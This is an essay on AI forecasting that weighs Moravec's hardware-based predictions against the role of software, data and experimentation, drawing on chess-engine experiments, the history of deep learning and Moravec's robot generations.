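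This is a good reply to anyone who judges a machine by its advertised speed, but it does not quite show that the largest trials were as small as the typical ones. Moravec mentioned that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays. Two dozen machines like his would have supplied 480 MIPS. He dismissed the method as impractical for routinely controlling a robot, but a researcher testing a learning program can wait for the result.

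Moravec also considered what would happen if someone confiscated the equipment of 99% of AI sites and gave it to the other 1%. Those sites would have a hundred times as much computing power, which would put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that they would still be ten times better off, so by Moravec's logic AI would still advance faster. Moravec eventually conceded that ten researchers, however well equipped, could not do enough trial and error. That concession makes his theory more plausible, but it also means that neither the power of the typical machine nor that of the largest one alone determines how fast AI advances.

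Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computer speed limited progress in those fields. Hanson questioned whether progress there tells us anything about the knowledge-limited fields they had chosen instead.

Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by imitating only conscious thought. He said most human ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. He may have been right, but he offered only a theory of why the knowledge-based programs had disappointed, with no example of one that improved when it ran on a better computer. I think Hanson had the stronger argument on this point, given the evidence available in 1998.

 

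### What two rising curves can show

Even within chess or speech recognition, the fact that hardware and performance rose together does not show that one caused the other. While computers were getting faster, AI also gained more researchers, data and published ideas. Any two quantities that climb for decades will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. Better performance can also lead to better hardware, as when chess programs attracted publicity that brought them better machines.

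Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and concluded that compute explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. Their chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019, rated on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and the compute that programs used grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points. Compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers attributed the other 12% to causes such as better algorithms.

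The 88% may overstate how much compute contributed, because a line fitted to ratings and compute also picks up gains from anything else that improved at a steady rate. If better algorithms had added exactly 15 points every year and faster machines the rest, the line would fit almost perfectly, and algorithms would seem to have contributed almost nothing.

A more informative measure is how much a given program gains from a faster machine. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points. At the growth rate that Thompson and colleagues found, that comes to about 28 points a year, or three-quarters of the total. This figure is rough because extra speed helps less as programs get stronger.

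In all five fields, performance rose by roughly the same amount each time compute grew by the same factor. Ten times as much compute improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, for instance, and another third would take ten times as much again. A field that depends on such gains will stop making them when its computers stop improving, which fits Moravec's account of the stall.

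Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to measure how much software had contributed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013), which published the work, defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Some of Grace's data fit that definition directly. For example, the organisers of competitions for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle, ran every entry on the same hardware. Elsewhere, Grace subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement.

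Gains from algorithms were generally 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and the noisy estimates were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that. The split was similar for Go and for some physics simulations. For factoring large numbers, Grace could not tell how much hardware had helped. The satisfiability programs improved by only 5–15% a year, while some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, roughly doubled in speed every year on modern hardware.

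Grace warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that improved most, so many of these estimates are probably optimistic. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a much stronger claim from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Grace's warning applies to that claim too. Grace also found that most improvements were small and that progress was fairly smooth over the years. This counts against the sceptical view that progress depends on a few great ideas, although Grace studied only problems that researchers already knew how to define and score.

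None of this shows why the algorithms improved. Programmers might have found better methods by thinking or by testing more candidates on faster computers. Subtracting the contribution of hardware removes only its direct effect, so any help it gave people in finding the algorithms is still counted in the software share.

### Old and new chess programs

Old chess programs still exist, so anyone can run them on a new computer, or run a new program at the speed of an old computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered prizes for such experiments. He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

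Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on hardware from its own time, and the test measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the test measures how much compute the old program needs to keep up. If the old program needs 10,000 times as much compute in the second match, but the new one needs less compute by a factor of only 100 in the first, then much of the progress came from adapting software to bigger machines.

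In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already done something close to the first match. Hippke ran 10,000 games among Stockfish 8 (a leading chess program from 2016), slowed-down copies of it and some older programs. To imitate slower computers, Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into MIPS, with an estimated error of about 20%.

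Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so with the right program a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. Stockfish's advantage over earlier programs was equivalent to at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on even older computers, which can do little with any program. Hippke kept memory constant, which may have overstated Stockfish's strength on the oldest machines.

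The result undermines a calculation that Moravec used to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when it played chess, because it examined 200 million positions a second and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. That was a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Stockfish needed about 44,000 times less computing than Deep Blue to play at Kasparov's level. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would have been using less than a millionth of his brainpower. The hardware used by the first program to succeed at a task is an upper limit on what the task requires, and it can be far more than necessary.

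A special-purpose supercomputer reached champion-level chess in 1997, only three years after a desktop computer could in principle have done so. If the program has to run on a 1994 desktop, the lag could be as long as 22 years, until Stockfish 8.

Stockfish doesn't need a modern computer to play at champion level, but programmers may have needed one to develop it. Its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones. Hippke reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) that a useful comparison takes at least 100 games. At about a minute per game, this takes less than two hours on a recent computer. The 1994 desktop was more than a thousand times slower, so the same games, with as many positions examined, would have taken about three months. A programmer could hardly have refined Stockfish that way in 1994. But chess programmers also had two more decades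 to think, and Hippke's experiment cannot separate the effect of that extra time from the effect of faster computers.

For the second match, Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a descendant of a program that had won a world championship in 1992. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so Hippke could not tell how far behind it was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Meanwhile, good desktop processors had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Software had therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. Hippke estimated that algorithms accounted for 50–70% of the gain in Elo, although all the games were fast.

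Software thus seems to matter more in these eight years than in the six decades that Thompson and his co-authors studied, but the two comparisons also involve different levels of play. Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995. A team with Stockfish 8 could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. A team with modern hardware could have spent more than 1,000 times less, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software matters more, because no practical amount of compute would bring Fritz up to that level. The relative importance of hardware and software has no single correct value, since the benefit of a better program depends on the machine that runs it.

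These experiments also don't count the compute used to make a program. One commenter on Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, a Go program built around a neural network. On a single processor core, looking at just one line of play per move, it reaches a strong amateur rank that older programs could not reach on large clusters of computers. It needs so little compute to run because its developers had already used a great deal to train it. On a test like Hippke's, nearly all of the improvement over older programs would look like better software.

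### Yudkowsky and Shulman

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected forecasts based on hardware in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). Much of the essay is an invented conversation, which begins with Moravec in 1988 predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's character replies that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. In Yudkowsky's view, ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the prediction.

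Some readers thought he had been unfair to Moravec. Christiano noted that in his 1988 book Moravec expected a sufficiently powerful $10 million supercomputer before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer with the same power only by 2030. Another commenter quoted a passage that put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, made the most important reply. He agreed that progress depends on compute, human effort and time. But compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort by only a few, so he thought forecasters should give compute "pride of place". He added that compute also helps software indirectly, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments and have more reason to adopt methods that work best on large machines. On this view, a good part of what Grace and Hippke counted as software progress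 resulted from hardware progress.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the stock of algorithms grows even when the number of researchers stays constant. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, with any reasonable advantage in compute. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and that returns fall steeply beyond that range. The main benefit of a new algorithm is that it keeps improving on a large machine, though it may be only slightly better on a small one.

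Xu's suggestion explains why Christiano got opposite answers for 1995 and 2015, and with it Shulman can accept Kosoy's examples. Software is still hard to predict, because someone has to find an algorithm with a wider range each time the old one reaches the end of its range. For Shulman to be right, researchers must find the new algorithm soon after larger machines arrive. Kosoy recognized this, and doubted that the relation between compute and performance would stay smooth across very different algorithms.

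The chess results support Yudkowsky on the third of his unknowns. An estimate of the computing power needed for champion-level play, based on Deep Blue in 1997, would have been too high by a factor of tens of thousands. If computing power doubles every year, as in Moravec's projections, it grows by a factor of 44,000 in about fifteen years. An error of fifteen years would be serious in a forecast for the next decade but tolerable in one for the next century.

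Shulman's claim about the indirect effect of hardware is harder to check, because the chess experiments measure how well programs play, not how people found them. More recent evidence on AI models is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes whose advantage grows with the compute used in training. That would fit Shulman's view well, since such changes help little until developers have large machines. But Epoch AI also reports that most software progress might come from better data, which would support his view only to the extent that developers used compute to improve the data.

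## Deep learning: ideas that worked only on larger computers

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a better test than chess of Shulman's claim that cheaper hardware indirectly improves software. Its main ideas have known dates, and Epoch AI has estimated the compute used for many of them. If the experimentation reply is right, each idea should have succeeded soon after researchers could afford the computers it needed.

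### Convolutional networks, 1989 to 2012

If every unit in a neural network connects to every point of an image, the network has too many weights to learn from a modest number of examples. A convolutional network avoids this by reusing weights. One small detector scans the image, perhaps 5 by 5 points at a time, and records where a feature such as an edge appears. The next layer averages neighbouring results, so the exact position of the feature matters less, and further layers detect combinations of features. Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan had designed a similar network, the Neocognitron, by 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network by backpropagation.

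*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, described a version that read digits from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 3.4% of the test digits. Once trained, it ran on a signal-processing board in a personal computer and could classify more than 30 digits a second. So the idea worked immediately on a small problem, using an ordinary computer of the time.

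Most computer vision researchers remained unconvinced for another 23 years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the right answer was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 18.2% of the images. Averaging the predictions of seven such networks cut this error rate to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training AlexNet's 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games.

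Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP for the 1989 network and 4.7 × 10^17 for AlexNet, about 300,000 times as much. Most of the increase came after 2004. LeNet-5, a successor to the digit network, used 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP in 1998, and a New York University network that recognised objects used about 10^12 in 2004. At Nordhaus's average rate of 55% a year, the same money bought about 700 times as much computing in 2004 as in 1989. Epoch AI's list is incomplete, but it suggests that researchers who used convolutional networks took little advantage of cheaper computing during those fifteen years.

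Krizhevsky and his co-authors gave some reasons in notes added when they republished the paper. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision system by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others because a neural network gave no insight into how to design one. Datasets were also small, typically tens of thousands of labelled images. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group introduced in 2009, grew to more than 15 million photographs from the web, labelled by people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. In the notes, Krizhevsky and his co-authors called this dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

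Some developers had enough computing power for AlexNet well before 2012. Epoch AI lists two statistical language models from June 2007 that used 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, both more than AlexNet used, on 400 and 1,500 processors. Spreading a neural network over so many processors would have been hard, but a rich developer with the photographs and a belief in the method could probably have managed something similar. In late 2010, NVIDIA began selling the gaming chip that AlexNet used, and a university group could then do the work on two of them. The lag was five years if counted from 2007, or about two if counted from late 2010, which is short enough to fit Moravec's view.

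### Networks for language, and the same network for images

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. In early versions, the training signal faded as it passed back through many words, so the network could not learn that one word depended on another much earlier. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this in 1997 with long short-term memory (LSTM), which adds memory cells that can hold information over many steps. Epoch AI estimates that their training runs took 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP.

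LSTM networks began to rival the best translation programs 17 years later. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), one LSTM network read an English sentence and another wrote it in French. A single GPU processed about 1,700 words per second, which was too slow, so the researchers divided the network among eight GPUs and trained it for about ten days. The averaged predictions of several such networks beat a standard phrase-based program, though not the best translation system of that year. Two years later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported about 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system on several language pairs. Google used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, around 200 million times as much as the first LSTM experiments, and its collections of translated text were several orders of magnitude larger than the public ones.

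Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. For each word, a transformer calculates how much weight to give every other word, and during training it can process all the words of a passage at once. An LSTM network has to process them in order, which leaves much of a GPU idle. The transformer did well at translation from the start, using only eight GPUs and 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. It had greater success when OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word of ordinary text, which led to GPT-3 in 2020. That same year, Google researchers cut images into patches and had a transformer process the patches like words. These vision transformers did worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million contest photographs, but better after training on a private Google collection of about 300 million images.

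The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in FLOP. The third column shows the largest training run on Epoch AI's list when each idea appeared, as a rough guide to the compute available at the time.

| Idea | First version | Largest run by then | Later success | Data behind the success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1989: 1.5 × 10^12 | the same run | AlexNet, 2012: 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.2 million labelled photographs |
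| LSTM | 1997: 3.2 × 10^13 | the same run | translation, 2014: 5.6 × 10^19 | sentences paired with human translations |
| Transformer for language | 2017: 7.4 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^21 | GPT-3, 2020: 3.1 × 10^23 | ordinary text, which needs no labels |
| Transformer for images | 2017: 7.4 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^21 | ViT-Huge, 2020: 4.3 × 10^21 | about 300 million images |

The first two ideas were initially tested with nearly as much compute as anyone then used for training, and they took 23 and 17 years to succeed. When the transformer appeared, Google had recently trained a model with about 900 times as much compute as the transformer used, and the later successes took only three years. This roughly fits the experimentation reply, since people can test a good idea quickly if large enough computers already exist. But by 2017 the field also had far more researchers and money, and after AlexNet many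 researchers expected larger networks to work better.

ViT-Huge counts against the view that hardware sets the pace of discovery, because it needed less compute than Google's 2016 translation system. Hardware did not delay it after 2017. Researchers still had to think of treating patches of an image as words, and they needed the images to train it on.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a similar change across 123 milestone systems. The compute used for training doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Only 19 of the systems in their analysis date from before 2010, so the earlier rate is uncertain. Growth sped up because researchers saw that large networks worked and spent more on them, not because computer prices began falling that much faster. Better AI software therefore led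 to the use of more computing power, as well as the reverse.

### Rerunning the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reprogrammed LeCun's 1989 digit network to see how much 33 years of progress could improve it. He used the original version, which had about four times as many independent weights as the one described above. Training had taken three days on a Sun workstation but took about 90 seconds on his laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster. He thought that a GPU and some reprogramming could make it another 100 times faster.

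The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy took the same number of images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to the same size. His copy of the network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%, compared with the 5.0% that LeCun's group had reported. He then added modern training methods one at a time.

First he replaced the formula that scores the network's errors during training. The network then got every training image right but misread 87 test digits, slightly more than before. This is overfitting, where a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of what they have in common. A newer procedure for adjusting the weights reduced the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one point in each direction, to vary the examples, reduced them to 43. Finally, he reduced the errors to 32 by using a simpler type of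 unit and adding dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the others cannot depend on them.

Karpathy also tried training on 50,000 images instead of 7,291. The table shows the number of test digits misread.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Better methods alone removed 50 errors, and more data alone removed 28. Together they removed 58, fewer than the sum, because both reduce overfitting. The difference between 32 errors with better methods alone and 24 with both changes is small enough to be partly luck. Karpathy also watched the test results while choosing his changes, so the modern error counts may be slightly too low.

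Faster hardware made it easier to use modern methods and more data, though it did not itself make the network more accurate. The modern methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Karpathy described the labour of labelling as the drawback of more data, but the extra data also required more computing. He ran through the 50,000 images 100 times, about 30 times as much training as in the original experiment, which would have taken around three months on the old workstation.

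The laptop's main advantage was faster trials. Someone training the network continuously in 1989 could test about 120 changes in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could test the same number in three hours. We can't infer from the experiment how much sooner a 1989 researcher with that laptop would have found the modern methods, because Karpathy already knew them.

Karpathy's experiment does show the limits of what better ideas could achieve without larger networks. After the changes above, he tried a few more without much success. A miniature vision transformer, with about as many weights and operations as the old network, could not match it. Other inventions, such as connections that skip layers, mostly help to train much larger networks. He concluded that someone who took modern ideas back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

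Karpathy's figures also suggest that the 1989 network used less compute than Epoch AI estimates. He counted about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions for each image, and 167,693 presentations of an image during training. If training takes three times as much arithmetic as reading the image, the total is 6 × 10^10 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 23 times higher, though it says its least certain figures could be wrong by a factor of 30. By Karpathy's count, AlexNet used about 7 million times as much compute as the 1989 network, rather than 300,000 times as much.

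### Inventing an idea and recognising that it is right

Inventing convolutional networks took far less computing than convincing other people of their value. LeCun's group invented its method on a workstation, where each run took three days. Persuading others that the same method would work on photographs required 1.2 million images and at least 300,000 times as much compute.

Before computers could train very large neural networks, informed people disagreed about whether backpropagation would work on them. In 1997, Bostrom judged that it "doesn't scale well" because training time tended to rise dramatically with the number of neurons. Eight years earlier, Le Cun and colleagues had used backpropagation to train a digit-reading network with 4,635 units, and reported that it scaled "far better than one would expect" from results on smaller, artificial problems. They thought the repetition in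 real data and the constraints they had built into the network kept training short. AlexNet, with 650,000 units, later showed that they were right about scaling, but their digit reader had not been enough evidence to settle the question.

This partly supports the software sceptics. Cheap computing did not remove the need to invent convolution, memory cells and attention, and people invented the first two on computers that were slow even by the standards of the 1990s. McCarthy was also right that existing machines could do more than people had yet programmed them to do, as Karpathy's 32 errors show.

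The sceptics expected the missing ideas to arrive at some unpredictable time after the hardware, but in these cases the ideas came first. The lag was therefore shorter than Vinge expected. Researchers didn't have to start looking for a method in 2010, because they could take one from 1989, enlarge it and correct its weaknesses.

The experimentation reply therefore needs to be revised. In the history of deep learning, small trials led to useful inventions but were poor evidence of how those inventions would perform at full size. For example, many researchers concluded from the experiments of the 1980s that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. Cheaper computers helped most by making large trials of existing ideas affordable. On the revised reply, a forecaster should look at when a full-sized trial becomes affordable, because even many small trials may not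 show whether an idea works at full size.

We know about these ideas because they succeeded. Researchers in 1990 had many others, most of which probably would not have worked on any computer. A history that covers only the successes makes old ideas look more reliable than they are. Estimating how often larger computers make a neglected idea work would also require counting the neglected ideas that people later tried on large computers without success. Histories of deep learning seldom mention those.

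### Methods that older computers could have run

Some of the improvements in deep learning needed no new hardware. Dropout is the clearest example. Hinton's group introduced it in 2012, but Karpathy's rerun shows that it would have helped in 1989, although training would have taken longer. Shifting the images is even simpler, and the 1989 work does not seem to have used it. At that time LeCun's group dealt with overfitting by designing networks with as few independent weights as possible, which was sensible because computers could not handle many weights anyway. AlexNet's developers wanted a network with 60 million weights, so they had a much stronger reason to look for other ways to reduce overfitting.

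In 2014, researchers improved a translation network without extra computing by feeding it the English words in reverse order, which put the start of each sentence close to the start of its translation. This raised the score of a single network from 26.2 to 30.6 on BLEU, a scale that measures how closely a translation resembles human ones. The standard phrase-based program scored 33.3, so the change closed more than half of the gap. When the researchers used the network only to choose among translations that the phrase-based program had proposed, reversing the words added just 0.2 points. The trick was therefore valuable only to people who had already built a large network that translated by itself.

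Another example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This takes less arithmetic than the smooth curve that earlier networks used, so older computers could have run it. In one test by AlexNet's developers, a network with ReLUs learned six times as fast as one with the smooth curve. They said that without ReLUs they could not have experimented with such large networks. But when Karpathy added ReLUs to the 1989 network and changed nothing else, it barely improved, so a researcher who had tried them on digits in 1989 might reasonably have given up on them.

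*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) measures what researchers had missed. By 2019 they could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute than in 2012. Part of the gain came from AlexNet's unnecessarily long training. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, the gain would have been 30-fold. Chips following the original Moore's law would have become 11 times better over those seven years, so algorithms improved faster than hardware.

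At Nordhaus's rate, computing takes between eight and nine years to become 44 times cheaper. With the methods of 2019, a group with the Toronto team's budget could therefore have afforded to train a network as good as AlexNet in about 2004, setting aside that ImageNet did not yet exist. Not knowing those methods delayed the researchers by about eight years, which is short compared with Moravec's range of dates.

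Finding an efficient method may take far more computation than running it. Researchers found the efficient networks of 2019 after seven years of experiments on ever larger machines, and partly by having computers search through possible designs. One such search at Google in 2016 used 800 GPUs and 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, over 4,000 times the computation used to train AlexNet.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of machine matters as well as the price of computing power. In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

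Hooker's main example is deep learning. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles this badly because it works through its instructions more or less in order and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. A GPU does thousands of multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

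Nobody designed GPUs for neural networks. Engineers built special machines for that purpose in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving them. Other special machines of the period, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's fifth-generation project, suited logic programming better. People who bought video games eventually paid to develop the chips that neural networks needed. Hooker therefore attributes the long neglect of deep learning largely to unsuitable hardware.

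AlexNet's developers gave a competing explanation, which emphasised labelled data. The language models of 2007 suggest that by then data was the greater obstacle, at least for rich companies. In the 1990s researchers lacked both data and computing power, and it is hard to say which would have helped more.

Hooker's argument matters for the experimentation reply because cheaper computing does not make all trials cheaper. It favours programs suited to existing chips. Capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from unfamiliar angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for multiplying tables of numbers. By Hooker's figures, designing a new chip takes two or three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. A manufacturer will seldom spend that on an idea that has not yet succeeded, even though the idea may need the chip to succeed.

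The first program to reach some ability is therefore not necessarily the best one. This is compatible with Moravec's argument, which was only that researchers would soon find a program that worked. But if general intelligence requires a kind of program that current chips run badly, cheaper GPUs would do little to shorten the search for that program. Hooker acknowledges that this is difficult to test, because nobody can rerun history with different hardware. Deep learning is a good example of an idea that poor hardware held back, but so far the argument lacks an example of an idea that would have beaten deep learning on another machine.

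### Moravec's dates

Moravec put the human brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to exceed this within about a decade, and home computers to reach it before 2030.

Supercomputers reached that speed early. Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. At that time, AI programs could play chess at world-champion level, read addresses on envelopes and take dictation, but they could not hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph.

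At its record speed, Blue Gene/L, the world's fastest computer in 2005, could have done all of AlexNet's training calculations in half an hour and those of the first transformer in eight hours. Real programs never run that efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed, AlexNet would have taken five hours and the transformer three days. The computer was therefore fast enough for methods that appeared seven and twelve years later, but GPT-3 would have taken 38 years even at the record speed.

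Moravec would have objected to counting this machine. He did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheap. He thought machines as capable as people would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Grace (2015) found this threshold hard to understand. A $1,000 computer that matched a brain and worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than a person earns. Grace estimated that a computer able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. Grace also estimated that hardware meeting Moravec's figure cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009.

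Moravec's paper also contains a reason to reject his threshold. He predicted that manufacturers would train robots on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into any number of machines. If so, a developer that trains an artificial worker on a supercomputer can run as many copies as it has computers for, and can afford to spend far more on the training than one worker is worth. AI companies have trained on far more computing power than one worker would justify. Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3 in 2020 and 200,000 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

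Grace's prices also give approximate dates for cheaper machines. At $3 for each billion FLOP per second, and with Grace's conversion from MIPS, the hardware for one brain cost about $90,000 in 2015. Grace estimated that prices fell tenfold every four years, which puts the $1 million machine in about 2011 and the $1,000 machine in about 2023. If performance per dollar after 2015 improved by only 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for recent AI chips, the second date becomes 2026. Both dates are consistent with Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" for home computers. By 2009 he was less confident and thought it would take another 20 or 30 years.

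By the end of 2026, AI systems could converse on almost any subject, write large programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They still could not do everything that people can, even in office work. If the standard is full human ability, the lags in the table are therefore minimums.

| Machine that reaches 10^14 operations per second | Approximate date | Time to the end of 2026 |
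|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer | 2005 | 21 years |
| Hardware cheaper to run than a $100-an-hour worker | 2009 | 17 years |
| $1 million computer | 2011 | 15 years |
| $1,000 computer | 2023 to 2026 | 0 to 3 years |

Moravec's prediction of a short lag is correct only if we use his choice of machine rather than the supercomputer. Even then, it is correct partly by accident, because he argued that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, whereas companies trained the systems of 2026 in enormous data centres.

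Training makes the comparison with a brain less favourable to Moravec. At his estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first twenty years. If one of these counts as one FLOP, training runs had passed that total by October 2019, when DeepMind had used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II, but AlphaStar did not learn what a twenty-year-old knows. Training Grok 4 took about 8,000 times the brain's twenty-year total. A computer that matches the brain's speed may be able to run a program of human ability, but developers have needed far more computing than that to produce one.

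## Robotics: experiments that happen in the physical world

The experimentation reply assumes that trials consist mainly of computation. That assumption looks weakest in robotics, Moravec's own field, because a robot has to move before anyone can tell whether its program works. AlexNet's developers needed days of computing for each training run and already had their photographs, so a faster chip shortened almost the whole trial. Moravec also made a detailed forecast for robots, with dates, computer speeds and the abilities he expected.

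### Four generations of robots

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes a mass-produced machine that would run programs for physical chores, much as a personal computer runs programs for handling data. Moravec expected four generations of it, each lasting about ten years, and modelled this forecast on the evolution of animals. His talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gave a computer speed for each generation.

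| Generation | Dates | Speed in MIPS | Comparable animal | Abilities promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | reptile | gets around buildings, finds and handles most everyday objects, runs programs for chores such as weeding or cooking particular dishes |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | mammal | learns on the job from success, failure and spoken praise or blame |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | primate | recognises what is around it, practises tasks in simulation, imitates people |
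| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | human | reasons about the world and turns general requests into detailed plans |

The 1991 essay illustrates the differences between robot generations with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow keeps banging it until the owner moves the robot or the manufacturer corrects the program. After enough knocks, a second-generation robot learns to chop with its other hand. A third-generation robot rehearses the dish many times in simulation and makes its mistakes there.

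Moravec revised these figures several times. The next table compares the 1994 talk with *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), and Scientific American's updated reprint of *Rise of the Robots* (2008).

| Version | First generation expected | First generation, MIPS | Second generation, MIPS | Third generation, MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
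| 1999 | by 2010 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5 million |
| 2003 | by 2020 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 2008 | by 2010 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 million |

The speed required for the first generation of robots rose twentyfold in fourteen years. The 2008 reprint raised the speed but kept the 2010 date given in 1999, even though 2010 was then only two years away.

Real robots had much slower computers than Moravec's schedule called for, at least at first. In 1995 Navlab V, a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States with a 25 MIPS laptop and drove itself more than 95% of the time. In 1999, according to Moravec, the smartest commercial mobile robots ran at about 10 MIPS, and only 10,000 mobile robots were at work worldwide, most of them following wires buried in factory floors. By 2008 an ordinary desktop computer exceeded 10,000 MIPS, but most industrial robots still had processors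 slower than 1,000 MIPS.

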